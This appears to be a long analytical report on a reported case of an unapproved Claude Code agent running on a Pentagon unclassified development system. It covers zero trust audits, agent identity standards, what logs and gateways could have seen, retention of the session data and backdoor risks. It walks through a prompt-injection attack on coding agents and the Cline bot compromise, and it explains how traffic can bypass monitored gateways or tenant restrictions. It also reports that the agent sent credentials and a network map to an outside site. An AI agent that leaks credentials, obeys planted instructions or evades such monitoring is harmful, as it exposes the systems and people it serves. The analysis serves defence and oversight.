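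The department's 2022 strategy sets a "target level", a minimum of 91 outcomes for every part of the department. The Department of the Air Force's *Office of the Chief Information Officer Conducts Zero Trust Update Deep Dive* gives the deadline as 30 September 2027. The Air Force's priorities included managing identity and access and dividing networks into small segments. In May 2024, DefenseScoop reported that officials had been told to move significantly faster than the original schedule.

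That was ambitious, judging by figures from the following year. The U.S. Army's *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters* cites the zero trust office's February 2025 count that the department's 58 components had completed 14% of the target-level activities, with what the office calculated as 31 months left. Marine Corps Colonel Gary Kipe, the office's chief of staff, said the department was doing well but was "not anywhere close to being done". In March 2026, according to MeriTalk, a defense official was still talking about getting everyone finished in time for 2027, and said that parts of the department had started at different paces.

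Outside checks have looked mainly at plans. The DoD Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, found in an April 2025 audit that the department had met most of Congress's zero trust requirements. The auditors examined 11 of the 45 component plans and found that four, including the National Guard Bureau's and the Defense Finance and Accounting Service's, lacked required elements. Officials said, among other reasons, that they first had to find out what equipment and software they had.

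Two months later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 24 of the Pentagon's business computing programmes. GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) found that four had no plan for meeting the zero trust deadline, and two had no strategy for reducing cybersecurity threats. A newer audit, GAO's *Cybersecurity* (18 November 2026), covers 22 civilian agencies but not the Pentagon. Almost all had complete plans, but only five had followed all the federal guidance that the auditors selected.

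These findings are weak evidence about the system in the Accenture case, because a component can have a perfect plan and an unprotected system, or the reverse. They do show that the department had not finished implementing zero trust, and was not yet due to finish, when the agent was running. The agent may therefore not have had to get past full zero trust protection.

### NIST's work on identities for AI agents

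Existing standards can already give an agent its own identity, but federal guidance on how to combine them for AI agents was still at an early stage in late 2026. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds working examples of security systems with commercial products, began with the concept paper by Booth and colleagues in February. The paper proposes a project with five main parts:

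- telling agents apart from people
- deciding what an agent may do
- linking it to the person who delegated the work
- recording its actions under its own identity
- tracking where its instructions and data came from

Much of the paper consists of questions, some of which fit the Accenture case closely. How should an agent prove that it has authority for a particular action? Should its identity last only as long as the task? If an agent combines data from several sources, how does anyone decide how sensitive the result is and whether the user may see it? The last question would matter on a system that several intelligence agencies share.

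The paper's answers rely mostly on existing technology. OAuth, a widely used standard, lets a person grant a program limited access without giving it a password, as when someone allows an app to read their calendar. SPIFFE, a framework for identifying running software, could give each agent its own cryptographic identity. The paper also discusses a standard for creating and withdrawing identities across several systems, which would help when an agent finishes its work or somebody has to stop it.

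*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an Identiverse conference listing, reports more than 600 formal responses. NIST drew on them for the August post. A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared on 27 October, two days before WIRED's article.

The project had not got much further by mid-November. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's web page, offers a summary of the comments and invites more. The page now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the February paper had "AI". A draft project description was still to come. NCCoE plans to produce a practice guide with example systems that organisations can copy. The guide would be advice, so the Pentagon would have to adopt it in its own rules before it bound anyone there.

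Even a finished guide might only partly cover a case like this one. Software development and deployment is one of the paper's three proposed uses, but the first phase focuses on agents that an organisation manages itself and excludes external agents from untrusted sources. Agents that belong to individuals might be covered later. A personal Claude Code account on a government system doesn't fit neatly into these categories, because the employee worked inside the organisation but the account did not belong to it. NIST acknowledged in its August post that consumer agents are harder to address, because an organisation has little control over such an agent's identity and may struggle to distinguish it from a person who uses the same login.

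Others have proposed stricter designs. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, argues that traditional identity systems assume long-lived human accounts and suit agents poorly. It proposes giving each agent a short-lived identity tied to verifiable facts, such as a signature of the code and model it is running. Systems would recheck that identity at every critical operation, so an altered agent would lose its access. Tobin South, the lead editor of a white paper for a project with Consumer Reports, emphasizes delegation more, with a framework for people to give agents authority in a form others can verify and audit.

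PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, an intelligence official, said in August that the government had no unified system across agencies for establishing the identity of AI agents. On a shared computer system, this would make it harder for one agency to recognise an agent that another had approved. It would not have prevented the computer system's owners from issuing local identities to approved agents or refusing them to unapproved ones.

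## What monitoring could have seen during the two months

An AI coding agent that works under an employee's login normally leaves traces on the workstation, at the internet gateway, and in the code repository, the cloud account and the identity system. If the published account is right, about two months passed before anyone acted on these traces. Most of them would have looked like a developer's ordinary work. The clearest sign was probably the steady connections to Anthropic's servers, but the network's operators could see them only if the traffic passed through their gateways.

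The system almost certainly kept some records. NIST's control catalogue, SP 800-53, calls on a system's owners to decide which events to log (AU-2) and to review the logs regularly (AU-6). Code repositories and cloud services also log many events by default. There is no public information on which events this system's owners chose to log or how often anyone read the logs.

### The workstation

The local part of Claude Code ran on the workstation. Security software on a managed computer typically records which programs start, under whose account, what commands they run and which servers they contact. Claude Code would appear in such a record under its own name or that of the software that runs it, and an administrator who searched for it could find it quickly. The speed of the work might also look odd, because an agent can open twenty files, change three of them and run a test in less time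 than a person needs to read one.

But developers' computers are busy anyway. A single command to build an application can start thousands of small programs, and developers write scripts to avoid typing each step. An alarm triggered by every burst of activity would therefore go off all day.

Claude Code keeps transcripts of its sessions on the machine where it runs. If nobody had deleted them, an investigator with access to that machine could read what the employee asked for and what the agent did. The transcripts are useful after a discovery, but they don't alert anyone by themselves. And if the employee used a private laptop, the Pentagon probably had no security software on it.

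### The internet gateways

NIPRNet connects to the public internet through a limited number of guarded gateways called Internet Access Points. According to a DISA page archived in 2016, a Web Content Filter there examined both unencrypted and encrypted web traffic and could block particular addresses. The filter was part of a wider programme to secure the Defense Department's unclassified networks.

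DISA later moved some of the traffic to the cloud, which left the inspection tools at the access points with less to examine. DISA's *Spring Look Book 2019* (2019) introduced Cloud Based Internet Isolation, which opens web pages in a secure cloud environment so that harmful code on a page never runs on the user's computer. The system was designed for browsing, and Claude Code doesn't need a browser to communicate with the model, so isolation alone would probably not have stopped the agent.

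DISA shares responsibility for the boundary with the military services, which run their own gateways. Air Combat Command's *Air Force Intranet Control* (2025) describes one such system, which controls all traffic between Air Force bases and the outside and includes more than 600 devices at base boundaries. Nobody has named the part of the department that owned the system the agent ran on, so it is unclear whose staff would have watched its traffic.

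An office that wants a direct line to a commercial internet provider, outside the approved access points, needs written approval from the department's Chief Information Officer. STIG Viewer's *Written mission justification approval must be obtained* (2024) reproduces this rule, which has a severity rating of "high". The stated reason is that past incidents had revealed the protection at NIPRNet's boundary to be insufficient. This wording may be older than the 2024 copy, and it doesn't concern AI tools.

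Claude Code encrypts its traffic, as almost all web software does. A gateway that doesn't decrypt this traffic can usually detect which server a computer contacts, when, and how much data it sends, but not the content. A gateway that performs TLS inspection (TLS is the standard encryption method for web traffic) decrypts each message, examines it, and encrypts it again before passing it on. This works only if the user's computer trusts the gateway's certificate, which administrators can arrange on computers they manage.

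TLS inspection wouldn't have stopped Claude Code from working. Anthropic's *Enterprise network configuration* says the program works with common inspection products without further setup once the computer trusts their certificate. With inspection in place, the operators could have searched the traffic for passwords, although there would have been a lot of it. It is not known how much of NIPRNet's encrypted traffic the gateways decrypted in 2026.

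Even without decryption, hundreds of exchanges a day with Anthropic's commercial servers should have been visible. The department's approved uses of Claude ran through Anthropic's partners in government deployments, so they would not normally have produced this traffic. President Trump's order of 27 February gave even more reason to question it. But the connections came from one developer on a network that serves millions of people. Developers' computers contact outside servers all day, for instance to download code libraries, and an encrypted connection to an AI company can look much like ordinary chatbot use in a browser.

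### How cloud systems connect to NIPRNet

The agent reportedly started cloud servers, so at least part of the system ran in a cloud, though nobody has said whether a commercial provider operated it. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025) sets the security requirements for commercial clouds that hold CUI. Its main rule on traffic, quoted in the DoD CIO's cloud security playbook, requires data travelling between NIPRNet and an outside provider's cloud at impact levels 4 and 5 to pass through a "boundary cloud access point". Data travelling between that cloud and the internet must go through NIPRNet's Internet Access Points and a buffer zone of protective servers. Only the DoD CIO can waive the rule.

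A cloud access point contains firewalls and systems that detect and block intrusions. Nextgov's *DISA releases cloud access point guidance* (2016) reported that its sensors let DISA monitor the passing traffic. But the access point's main purpose is to protect the department's network from attacks from the cloud. The DoD CIO's playbook stresses that it doesn't protect the application in the cloud or the virtual network around it. That is the responsibility of the "mission owner", the organisation that runs the application. An agent that edits code and starts servers inside the cloud can do most of this work without sending anything suspicious through the access point.

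The playbook also describes a "cloud native access point", which lets authorised people reach Pentagon systems in a commercial cloud "from anywhere, at any time, from any device". A developer at home can use it without going through the department's network. If the local part of Claude Code ran on that developer's laptop, it would communicate with the model over the home internet connection. The Pentagon would see an authorised user sending commands, but no traffic to Anthropic.

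Nobody has reported that this system had such an entrance, and the published accounts place the coding environment on NIPRNet. They leave open where the local program ran, however, and the gateways' view of it depends heavily on the answer:

| Where the local program ran | Its route to Anthropic | What NIPRNet's gateways could see |
|---|---|---|
| On a Pentagon computer connected to NIPRNet | Through an Internet Access Point | The connections, and their content if the gateway decrypted them |
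| On a server in a Pentagon cloud | Through an Internet Access Point, if the operators followed the rule | The same, but coming from a server and harder to link to a person |
| On a laptop outside the network | Over a home, hotel or company connection | None of the exchanges with Anthropic |

### Blocking Claude Code or admitting only managed accounts

An organisation that controls its gateway can stop Claude Code fairly easily, because the program depends on a short list of servers. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program sends model requests to the company's API server. Users with ordinary Claude accounts log in through claude.ai, while developers who pay by usage log in through a separate platform site. Other servers supply updates and release notes. The program also sends Anthropic data about how it is running unless users switch this off.

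Blocking the API server would cut a personal account off from Claude, but customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft could still use it through those companies' clouds, and their traffic would go there instead. Even then, the agent's tool for fetching web pages normally sends Anthropic a request to check whether a site is safe, so a gateway could detect the program from those requests.

Some organisations want to allow their own Claude accounts and refuse all others. Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes a way to do this for business customers:

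1. An employee's copy of Claude Code sends an encrypted request towards Anthropic.
2. The organisation's proxy, a server that handles its outgoing web traffic, decrypts the request and adds a line listing the permitted organisations.
3. The proxy encrypts the request again and sends it on.
4. Anthropic checks whether the user's account belongs to an organisation on the list. If it doesn't, Anthropic refuses the request and the user sees a message about network policy.

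A personal account would fail the check in step 4. The restriction applies to web and desktop use, as well as to the keys and tokens that programs use to log in.

Government customers have a similar tool. Anthropic's *Tenant restrictions* gives the example of a contractor who supports several agencies and has an account with each. An agency can use the tool to keep work from its own network in its own account. But this version covers only requests to Claude for Government, a separate service. An agency would need the business version or a complete block to keep out personal accounts on the commercial service. A complete block would have been simpler for a department that was removing Anthropic's products anyway.

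Both versions fail if the request doesn't pass through the organisation's proxy. Anthropic applies the restriction only when it finds the added line. A request from a laptop on a home connection doesn't have one, so to Anthropic it looks like any other customer's request. Anthropic therefore advises agencies to combine the restriction with controls that force their computers to use the proxy. The proxy must also delete any such line that arrives from the user's computer. Otherwise a user who knows the method can add their own list and may get around the restriction.

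Anthropic's *Restrict access to Claude with IP allowlisting* describes a separate setting that lets a business customer accept requests to its own Claude account only from approved network addresses. This keeps outsiders out of the company's account but doesn't affect an employee's use of a private account.

If the agent in the Accenture case really ran for two months on a personal account, either a gateway allowed its traffic to Anthropic or the traffic took another route. A relay server that disguised the traffic could also explain it, but no account mentions one. The department might have had a good block in place and still missed an agent on an outside laptop.

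### The code repository

The agent reportedly wrote code and saved it into the system. Developers normally keep code in a repository, which stores every saved change, or "commit", with a name, a time and the exact lines that changed. The repository's server also logs which credential uploaded the change and, if colleagues have to approve changes, who approved it.

The agent's commits could have stood out if the number or size of commits jumped when the agent started, or if some arrived at night. Claude Code also adds a line to its commits by default that names Claude as co-author. Unless the employee turned this off, the project's history may have shown that the agent was in use. Nobody has reported whether the commits contained the line.

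Any colleague who read the history could have noticed the agent, but automated checks probably would not have. The government scans code with static application security testing, which looks for known kinds of programming mistakes without running the software. Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, says in 凤凰网's account that these tests can miss logic errors introduced when the code was generated, and that the speed at which AI produces code puts more pressure on reviewers. The tests are also not designed to identify who wrote the code, so clean code from an unapproved agent would pass.

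A jump in output also has innocent explanations. The employee might have been close to a deadline or have brought in code written earlier. By 2026, a developer might also have had approved AI help through GenAI.mil. A manager would have had little reason to complain about faster work.

### The cloud account

Cloud services record the commands that users send them, including who requested a new server, when, from which network address, and whether the service allowed it. Their bills provide another record of usage. An unusually large server, a server in a region the project never used, or a command from an unfamiliar address would be worth asking about.

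However, cloud developers create and delete servers every day, often with scripts, and an agent doing so for the employee's project would leave much the same log entries. The bill would help detect the agent only if the agent wasted resources.

The DoD CIO's playbook recommends that developers describe each server in a text file, keep the file in the repository and let an automated process build the server from it. It also advises continuous monitoring for unauthorised changes. Unauthorised servers would then be easier to spot, because an administrator could compare the running servers with the files. A server without a file is either a mistake or a more serious problem. But the comparison would miss a server if the agent wrote the file first, as a careful developer would, because the two would match.

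The playbook, which is only guidance, is stricter about production environments and advises against letting any person change them directly. If the agent worked in one, as 商傳媒 and IBTimes UK report, and the owners followed the advice, any direct change by the agent should have failed or set off an alarm.

Another recommendation is to grant administrator rights only for a limited time and a stated task, and to log each grant. An agent that needed those rights for two months would have left a long series of requests in the employee's name, which might have led someone to ask why one developer needed them so often. If the employee had permanent administrator rights, there would be no such requests.

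Who reads these logs also matters. Before a system in a commercial cloud can connect to the department's network, its owner must register it and submit an agreement with a cybersecurity service provider, an organisation that monitors the system and responds to attacks. If this system was in a commercial cloud, there should be a document naming the people responsible for monitoring it, but it is not public. On a project run largely by a contractor, some people with access to the logs may have been the employee's colleagues.

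### The identity system

The identity system checks who a user is and records each login, usually with the time, credential type, device and network address. Unusual entries would include simultaneous sessions from different places, a session that seemed to have no break long enough for sleep, and a login with a password or key when the employee normally used a card.

An agent working inside the employee's open session might leave none of these, because the identity system would record only the employee's normal login that morning.

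If the agent got in with a copied key or token, as the source's remark about bypassed login controls may suggest, the identity system might have no record of some of its work. An analyst could discover this by comparing the identity system's log with the cloud account's. For example, the cloud log might show forty commands from the employee on a Sunday, while the identity log shows no login since Friday. Either record would look fairly harmless alone, but together they show that something acted under the employee's identity without a fresh login. To catch this automatically, analysts need both logs in one place and a rule that compares them. Programs with long-lived keys legitimately produce the same pattern, so the rule would also need a list of those programs to exclude.

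### Whether the Pentagon had to monitor the user

User activity monitoring goes beyond these system logs by tracking a particular person. *How CNSSD 504 Defines UAM*, a bulletin from the National Insider Threat Task Force, quotes the government's definition from a 2014 directive, which covers the ability "to observe and record the actions and activities of an individual, at any time". Such tools can record keystrokes and take screenshots. A recording of the employee's screen could have shown the agent at work, which an ordinary login record could not.

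Monitoring of user activity is mandatory on classified networks, but NIPRNet is not a classified network. National minimum standards, which a presidential memorandum sent to agencies in November 2012, require programmes against insider threats. The instruction that now governs the Pentagon's own programme (DoD, 2024) summarises those standards and refers to monitoring user activity "on classified networks".

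The rules for unclassified systems are less clear. The Pentagon's earlier directive on insider threats, first issued in 2014, said more broadly that the programme would draw on "the monitoring of user activity on DoD information networks", which would include NIPRNet. But using information from such monitoring is different from requiring it on every computer. *How monitoring user activity on unclassified networks can help protect classified networks*, a Federal News Network commentary that cites breach figures from 2022, noted that no directive required it on unclassified networks and argued that agencies should do it anyway, since most federal employees spend most of their time on them.

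This system's owners may have had to monitor its users even though it was on NIPRNet. The 2014 directive behind the government's definition concerns "national security systems", and this system may be one because intelligence agencies reportedly used it. No official has said how the department classified it.

The department was also slow to write its own policy. In July 2019, DoD OIG's *Evaluation of Combatant Commands' Insider Threat Programs* recommended that the CIO issue a policy and strategy for user activity monitoring, which the department's directive already required. The recommendation was still open in April 2024. In 2023, after Jack Teixeira of the Air National Guard leaked classified documents online, the department responded by planning a joint office to oversee user activity monitoring and improve threat monitoring "across all DOD networks". ClearanceJobs, a news site for people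 with security clearances, thought this was not enough. It is unclear how far the office had extended monitoring to unclassified development systems by 2026.

Monitoring helps only if analysts regard the behaviour as a threat. The Pentagon's definition of an insider threat, as GAO reproduces it, includes a person with authorised access who breaks a law or policy "knowingly or unknowingly" and may cause harm by doing so. That could include an employee who only wanted to finish work faster. But detection rules that look for someone copying secret files or planning to leave the job might miss a developer who writes more code than usual.

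### What auditors have found about Pentagon monitoring

Recent audits reveal weaknesses near this problem, but none of them measures how well the department monitors unclassified development systems.

The newest report, GAO's *Industrial Security* (April 2026), found that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency carried out less than 40% of its required inspections of contractor facilities. The agency's computer system also lacked the analytic tools to identify risks and regional trends easily. According to GAO, the agency had over 470 people for this work in the 2025 fiscal year and documented 815 security violations by contractors. Both the inspections and the violations concern classified information, so an inspector would not necessarily have looked at an account on NIPRNet.

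In November 2025 GAO reported on the risks of publicly available data about the military. Eight of the ten Pentagon components it reviewed had not assessed threats in all the required areas, which included insider threats. Most had focused on operations security, the protection of information about military activities. A component that has not assessed insider threats is less likely to have considered employees bringing in their own AI agents, though GAO did not ask about that.

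The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD Component Insider Threat Reporting* (2022) found that the Army, the Navy, the Marine Corps, the Defense Logistics Agency and the Defense Health Agency did not consistently report insider threat incidents to the department's central analysis office. If that was still true in 2026, one component could have dealt with an unapproved agent without the others hearing of it. The Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (December 2025) summarised reports published from March 2021 to October 2024 on the use of unclassified networks and outside messaging services for sensitive discussions. Staff had evidently been turning to convenient outside tools well before coding agents became common.

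Only older audits deal directly with user activity monitoring. In 2015 the DoD OIG found that the military services did not fully meet the minimum standards for it. The same year GAO reported that three of the six components it examined had developed a baseline of normal user activity. Without a baseline, software cannot easily detect that a developer's account has become unusually busy. The components may have improved considerably since then.

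### Possible explanations for the delay

At least four explanations could account for the two months, and more than one may apply. They appear here from most to least likely, judging by how such systems usually work and the few details in the coverage.

The systems most likely recorded the agent's work but raised no alert. The agent had a valid login, did the kind of work the employee had been hired to do, and reportedly acted in the employee's name. This explanation doesn't require anyone to have switched off a log or ignored a warning. It is weakest at the gateway, where it should have been easy to set an alert for connections to a company that the department was removing from its systems.

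That difficulty would not arise if the traffic bypassed the monitored path. If the local program ran on an outside laptop, its traffic to Anthropic would never have passed through NIPRNet's gateways. This is nearly as likely, and it fits well with the first explanation, since the repository and the cloud account would still have recorded what looked like normal work. But the reports place the coding environment on NIPRNet, and an agent running inside it would have used the department's own route to the internet unless the owners had a waiver or broke the rule.

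An alert may also have appeared without anyone following it up, though no source mentions one. Security teams receive many false alarms, and an analyst might have seen a known developer's name and closed the case. According to 凤凰网, WIRED's sources say Accenture employees did not at first treat the incident as serious or urgent. That describes their reaction after they learned of it, so it is weak evidence about earlier warnings.

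A complete absence of logs is the least likely explanation, because several separate systems would all have to be missing records, and some of them keep records by default. Missing records in one place are much more plausible. The workstation may have had no monitoring software, or the owners may have deleted old gateway records before anyone thought to look for Claude Code.

Investigators could distinguish these explanations with fairly ordinary records:

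| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Logs but no alert | Entries for the agent's work in the logs, and no matching warning in the alert history |
| Traffic outside the monitored path | Commands arriving from an outside network address, and no connections to Anthropic in the gateway logs |
| An alert that nobody followed up | A warning from the two months that an analyst closed or never opened |
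| No log | Logging settings from the time that left out the relevant events, or a retention period that was too short |

None of this evidence is public. Anthropic may also hold a useful part of it, since its servers receive a network address with every request. Those addresses could show whether the requests from the employee's account came from the Pentagon's network, through a gateway that could have stopped them, or from a home connection that bypassed the gateway.

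## What the agent sent out and what it left behind

If the published account is right, data left the Pentagon system for both a third-party website and Anthropic, whose servers run the model. WIRED reported that the agent appears to have sent the website the employee's login credentials, some passwords and a map of NIPRNet. The transfer to Anthropic is an inference from how Claude Code works. The agent also left code and cloud servers in the system, and these could cause problems long after somebody closed the account.

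### The third-party website

According to 凤凰网, the transfer happened while the agent was connecting to outside tools. Nobody has published what the agent sent or explained why it included passwords. Developers' settings files often hold passwords next to harmless options, and the agent may have uploaded a whole file to an online service to track down an error. Some outside tools ask for a key so that they can act for the user, and the agent may have supplied one. It may also have followed instructions that an outsider had planted.

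The "map of NIPRNet" probably covered only a small part of the network, since an agent in one coding environment would mostly see nearby servers and connections. The agent might have listed their addresses for its own work.

Antipov calls the recipient a service and says nobody knows whether anyone could have used the data. WIRED withheld the name to avoid exposing the system further.

Claude Code's safety check on websites does little to stop an agent from sending out secrets. According to Anthropic's *Data usage* documentation, the check only compares the site's name with a blocklist. Anthropic doesn't see the full address or the page's contents through it, and an agent can also skip the check by reaching a website with an ordinary command.

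### What NIST's "high risk" means

According to Bot Mutiny, which cites WIRED, NIST had previously labelled the website "high risk". The reason was a flaw through which attackers could slip their own commands to an AI coding agent and steal credentials. The warning most likely concerns the software behind the site, since NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a public catalogue of known software flaws, and does not keep a general list of dangerous websites.

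Each flaw in the catalogue has a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. Many entries also have a severity score from 0 to 10, based on how easily an attacker can use the flaw and how much damage it allows. NIST rates scores from 0.1 to 3.9 as low, 4.0 to 6.9 as medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as high and 9.0 to 10 as critical. The older version 2 of the scoring system has no critical band, and its high band runs from 7.0 to 10.

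Small differences can change the rating. Under version 3.1, a flaw scores 7.5 if anyone on the internet can easily use it to read secret data, with no login and no action by the victim. The score drops to 6.5 (medium) if the victim must first do something, such as open a file. A flaw that needs no such action scores 9.8 (critical) if the attacker can also alter the data and shut the software down.

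The score measures how bad an attack could be, not whether anyone has carried one out. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a separate catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and no account of the Accenture case mentions an entry there.

NIST rates fewer flaws than it used to. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) describes a change in April, after more than two years in which the institute had struggled to keep up. NIST blamed a 263% rise in submissions between 2020 and 2025, and the first three months of 2026 brought nearly a third more than the same period a year earlier. It still lists the other flaws, but treats them as "lowest priority" and doesn't add details to them immediately. The security company Tenable gives the three groups that NIST still prioritises:

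- flaws in CISA's catalogue of known attacks
- flaws in software that the federal government uses
- flaws in critical software, as a 2021 executive order defines it

If NIST rated this flaw after the change, the flaw probably belonged to one of these groups. But WIRED wrote "previously" without giving a date, at least in the retellings, so the rating may predate the change.

### Prompt injection

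The flaw as WIRED describes it would allow prompt injection, in which somebody plants text where an AI agent will read it, so that the agent follows the planter's instructions. The attack works because a language model receives the user's request, the files it opens and the web pages it reads as one stream of text. It has no fully reliable way to tell which parts are orders. A typical attack on a coding agent goes like this:

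1. The attacker hides an instruction in a web page, an error message or the notes that come with a code library.
2. A developer gives the agent an ordinary task, and the agent opens that text along the way.
3. The model mistakes the instruction for part of the task. The instruction might be to attach the settings file to the next request "for diagnosis".
4. The local program carries out the command with the developer's rights, and the passwords leave with the file.

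AI companies train their models to ignore such instructions, and permission requests give the user a chance to stop them. Neither defence is complete.

A case from February 2026 shows how a sentence planted where an AI agent will read it can lead to a tampered software release. Cline, which makes an AI coding tool, had set up a bot based on Claude to sort the problem reports that anyone could post on its page on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that instructions in a report's title could make the bot install malicious software, and that an attacker could then steal the credentials Cline used to publish new versions. Khan disclosed this on 9 February. Cline removed the bot, but when it replaced its credentials it deleted the wrong one. Eight days later somebody used the credential it should have deleted to publish an altered version of Cline's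 tool, which installed another AI agent on users' computers. People downloaded it about 4,000 times before Cline withdrew it.

The Accenture case could have gone the same way. The agent had an administrator's login, it contacted a site with a suitable flaw, and the data it appears to have sent are what a thief would want. But 商傳媒 notes that there is no public evidence that anyone exploited the flaw. The same facts also fit a careless upload, and such uploads are common enough that there is no need to assume a planted instruction.

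If a record of the session survives, an investigator could try to settle the question by reading the text the agent received just before the transfer. A planted instruction would appear there.

The flaw could matter even if the upload was an accident, because an attacker who later broke into the site might find the credentials there. WIRED's source was worried about this and described an outsider who could log in unnoticed.

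### What an intruder gains from a login and a map

A stolen login is useful to an intruder because it makes them look like the employee. Most security systems are designed to detect break-ins, and someone with a valid login doesn't need to break in. With administrator rights, the intruder could also create a second account or a new access key and still get in after the employee's password changed.

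How useful the login would be to an intruder depends on what kind of credential it was and whether the intruder could reach the system from outside. Nobody has published either detail. A long-lived access key would be the most dangerous to lose. The transfer apparently included several passwords, some of which may have belonged to other systems.

The IT consultant Matt Triner told WIRED, according to 商傳媒, that a network map is crucial to an attacker who wants to identify important assets and understand how systems connect. An intruder without a map has to explore, usually by contacting many machines to see which of them answer, and defenders look for that kind of probing. With a map, the intruder can go straight to the server that stores the backups or manages everyone's logins.

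A network map is also harder to invalidate than a password, which the owners can replace in a minute. Changing the layout of a network takes months and may break the software that depends on it. But maps go out of date, and this one may have covered only a few servers.

商傳媒's 30 October article claims that the Defense Department treats all non-public information about NIPRNet as classified. This is doubtful, because the same article wrongly put the agent on SIPRNet, and a network for unclassified data could hardly function if every fact about it were secret. The department may well consider the map sensitive, even if it isn't classified.

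### What reached Anthropic, and for how long

The ordinary traffic to Anthropic was probably much larger than the transfer to the website. Over two months, that traffic could have included much of the code the agent worked on and any passwords in the files it opened.

How long Anthropic keeps the material depends mainly on a privacy setting it introduced in August 2025 (*Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025). The setting lets holders of personal accounts (the Free, Pro and Max plans) decide whether Anthropic may use their chats and coding sessions, including Claude Code sessions on those plans, to train future models. New users choose when they sign up, and existing users had until 8 October 2025, so the employee had almost certainly chosen before connecting the Pentagon system.

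Some developers instead pay Anthropic by usage, and its commercial terms then apply even to private individuals. The more detailed reports don't specify which kind of account the employee had.

The table combines the retention periods in *Data usage* with those in Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a help page for personal accounts.

| Situation | What Anthropic keeps | For how long |
|---|---|---|
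| Personal plan, training allowed | Chats and coding sessions, with identifying details removed | Up to 5 years |
| Personal plan, training refused | Coding sessions | 30 days |
| The user deletes a conversation | A copy on Anthropic's storage systems | Up to 30 more days |
| An automated check flags a session for breaking the usage policy | Prompts and replies | Up to 2 years |
| The same | The check's scores | Up to 7 years |
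| The user sends a bug report from within Claude Code | The full conversation, including code | 5 years |
| Pay-by-usage account, standard terms | Prompts and replies | 30 days |

Anthropic may keep sessions longer if the law requires it or to resolve a dispute.

If the training setting was on, Pentagon code could have become training material. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026) says the company may use the entire conversation. This excludes raw content from connectors, which link Claude to services such as Google Drive, unless it is copied into the conversation. That exception does not seem to cover files that Claude Code reads from disk. If the user later turns the setting off, Anthropic stops using the sessions for future training, but it cannot remove them from models it has already trained. The company also uses automated tools to filter or disguise sensitive data,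 but there is no public information on how well these would recognise a Pentagon server address, which looks like any other server address.

If the employee had refused to let Anthropic train on the sessions, the shorter retention period would have protected the Pentagon's data better. It could also have made it harder for investigators to find out what the agent had done. Thirty days is about half the reported run, so Anthropic might have deleted the first month's sessions before anyone discovered the agent. The transcripts on the user's machine also last only 30 days by default.

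Business customers have more control, though less than they had in 2025. They can arrange for Anthropic to keep nothing after a session. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* introduced an exception on 9 June 2026, under which the company stores prompts to its most capable models, and the replies, for 30 days to look for misuse. In November, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that enterprise customers could now keep these records on their own servers. The June rule didn't affect personal accounts, because Anthropic was already keeping their data.

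These periods don't apply to the third-party website, which presumably follows its own terms. The 8 July 2026 changes listed in Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* include more detail on what personal users share with another company when they connect its service to Claude. Deleting a conversation at Anthropic does not delete what the agent sent to the other company.

### How unclassified facts can reveal classified ones

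The reported contents of the transfer to the website don't include any CUI. But an intruder with the login could have read the CUI in the system, and the agent may have sent some of it to Anthropic.

Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order that sets out the American classification rules, lets officials classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that none of them reveals alone. Jake Williams's example of the hazardous material and its building is one such case.

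This can happen with more routine documents too. In an invented example, a supply office orders a replacement pump for a type of submarine, a training calendar shows that one crew has postponed an exercise for three weeks, and a travel form lists two pump specialists going to that crew's base. A clerk without a clearance could handle any one of these documents, but someone who reads all three can work out which submarine can't sail and roughly how long it will be out of service.

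People often miss such combinations because each document usually passes through a different office. A search tool or an AI agent can bring the documents together in seconds. If the agent opened several such files in one session, Anthropic's record of that session and the transcript on the employee's machine would also contain the combination. An administrator login to a system that several intelligence agencies share could let an intruder see the same files together. Whether this happened depends on what the system held and what the agent opened, neither of which is public.

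### The code and the servers

The agent reportedly saved code into the system in the employee's name and had the access to start cloud servers. The code remains after the agent stops, and other developers may build on it. Any server the agent started would also keep running until somebody shut it down.

A forgotten server is a risk even if nobody meant harm. It misses security updates, and it may hold copies of passwords or accept connections that the developer needed only briefly. Cloud servers often have their own access keys, so an intruder who takes over one server may be able to reach others. No account specifies how many servers the agent started or whether any are still running.

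The code is more of a worry because developers may move it to SIPRNet or JWICS after testing. The transfer roughly follows this order:

1. Developers write the tool and test it on NIPRNet.
2. Automated scanners and human reviewers examine the code.
3. An authorised person moves the approved version through a controlled crossing to the classified network.
4. Staff on the classified network install the tool and test it again.

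Williams warned about a backdoor, a hidden way to get around a program's normal controls. It would have to pass all the checks. Such code could run normally on NIPRNet and do something else once it detected that it was on SIPRNet, so a successful test on NIPRNet would prove little about how it would run on SIPRNet.

The backdoor would then have trouble sending data out, because the classified networks have no connection to the internet. According to 商傳媒, Williams says stealing data from these networks is relatively difficult. He thinks the malicious code would more likely attack from within, most likely through a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many machines flood a system with requests until it slows down or stops. That could delay intelligence work and make people distrust their tools. It is less alarming than a leak of secrets, but it could be serious for an analyst who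 needs the system in a crisis.

All this assumes that somebody took the credentials from the website, used them in time, and found a tool that was due to move. There is no public evidence that any of this happened. Nobody has said that code from this system was going to a classified network either, though the intelligence agencies that reportedly used the system also work on classified networks.

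### What static analysis catches

Many static analysis tools trace how data could move through a program. Suppose a web page asks for a surname and the program pastes the answer into a database command. A visitor could type part of a database command instead of a name and make the program delete or reveal records. Such a tool flags this flaw because the visitor's input reaches a sensitive command without being checked.

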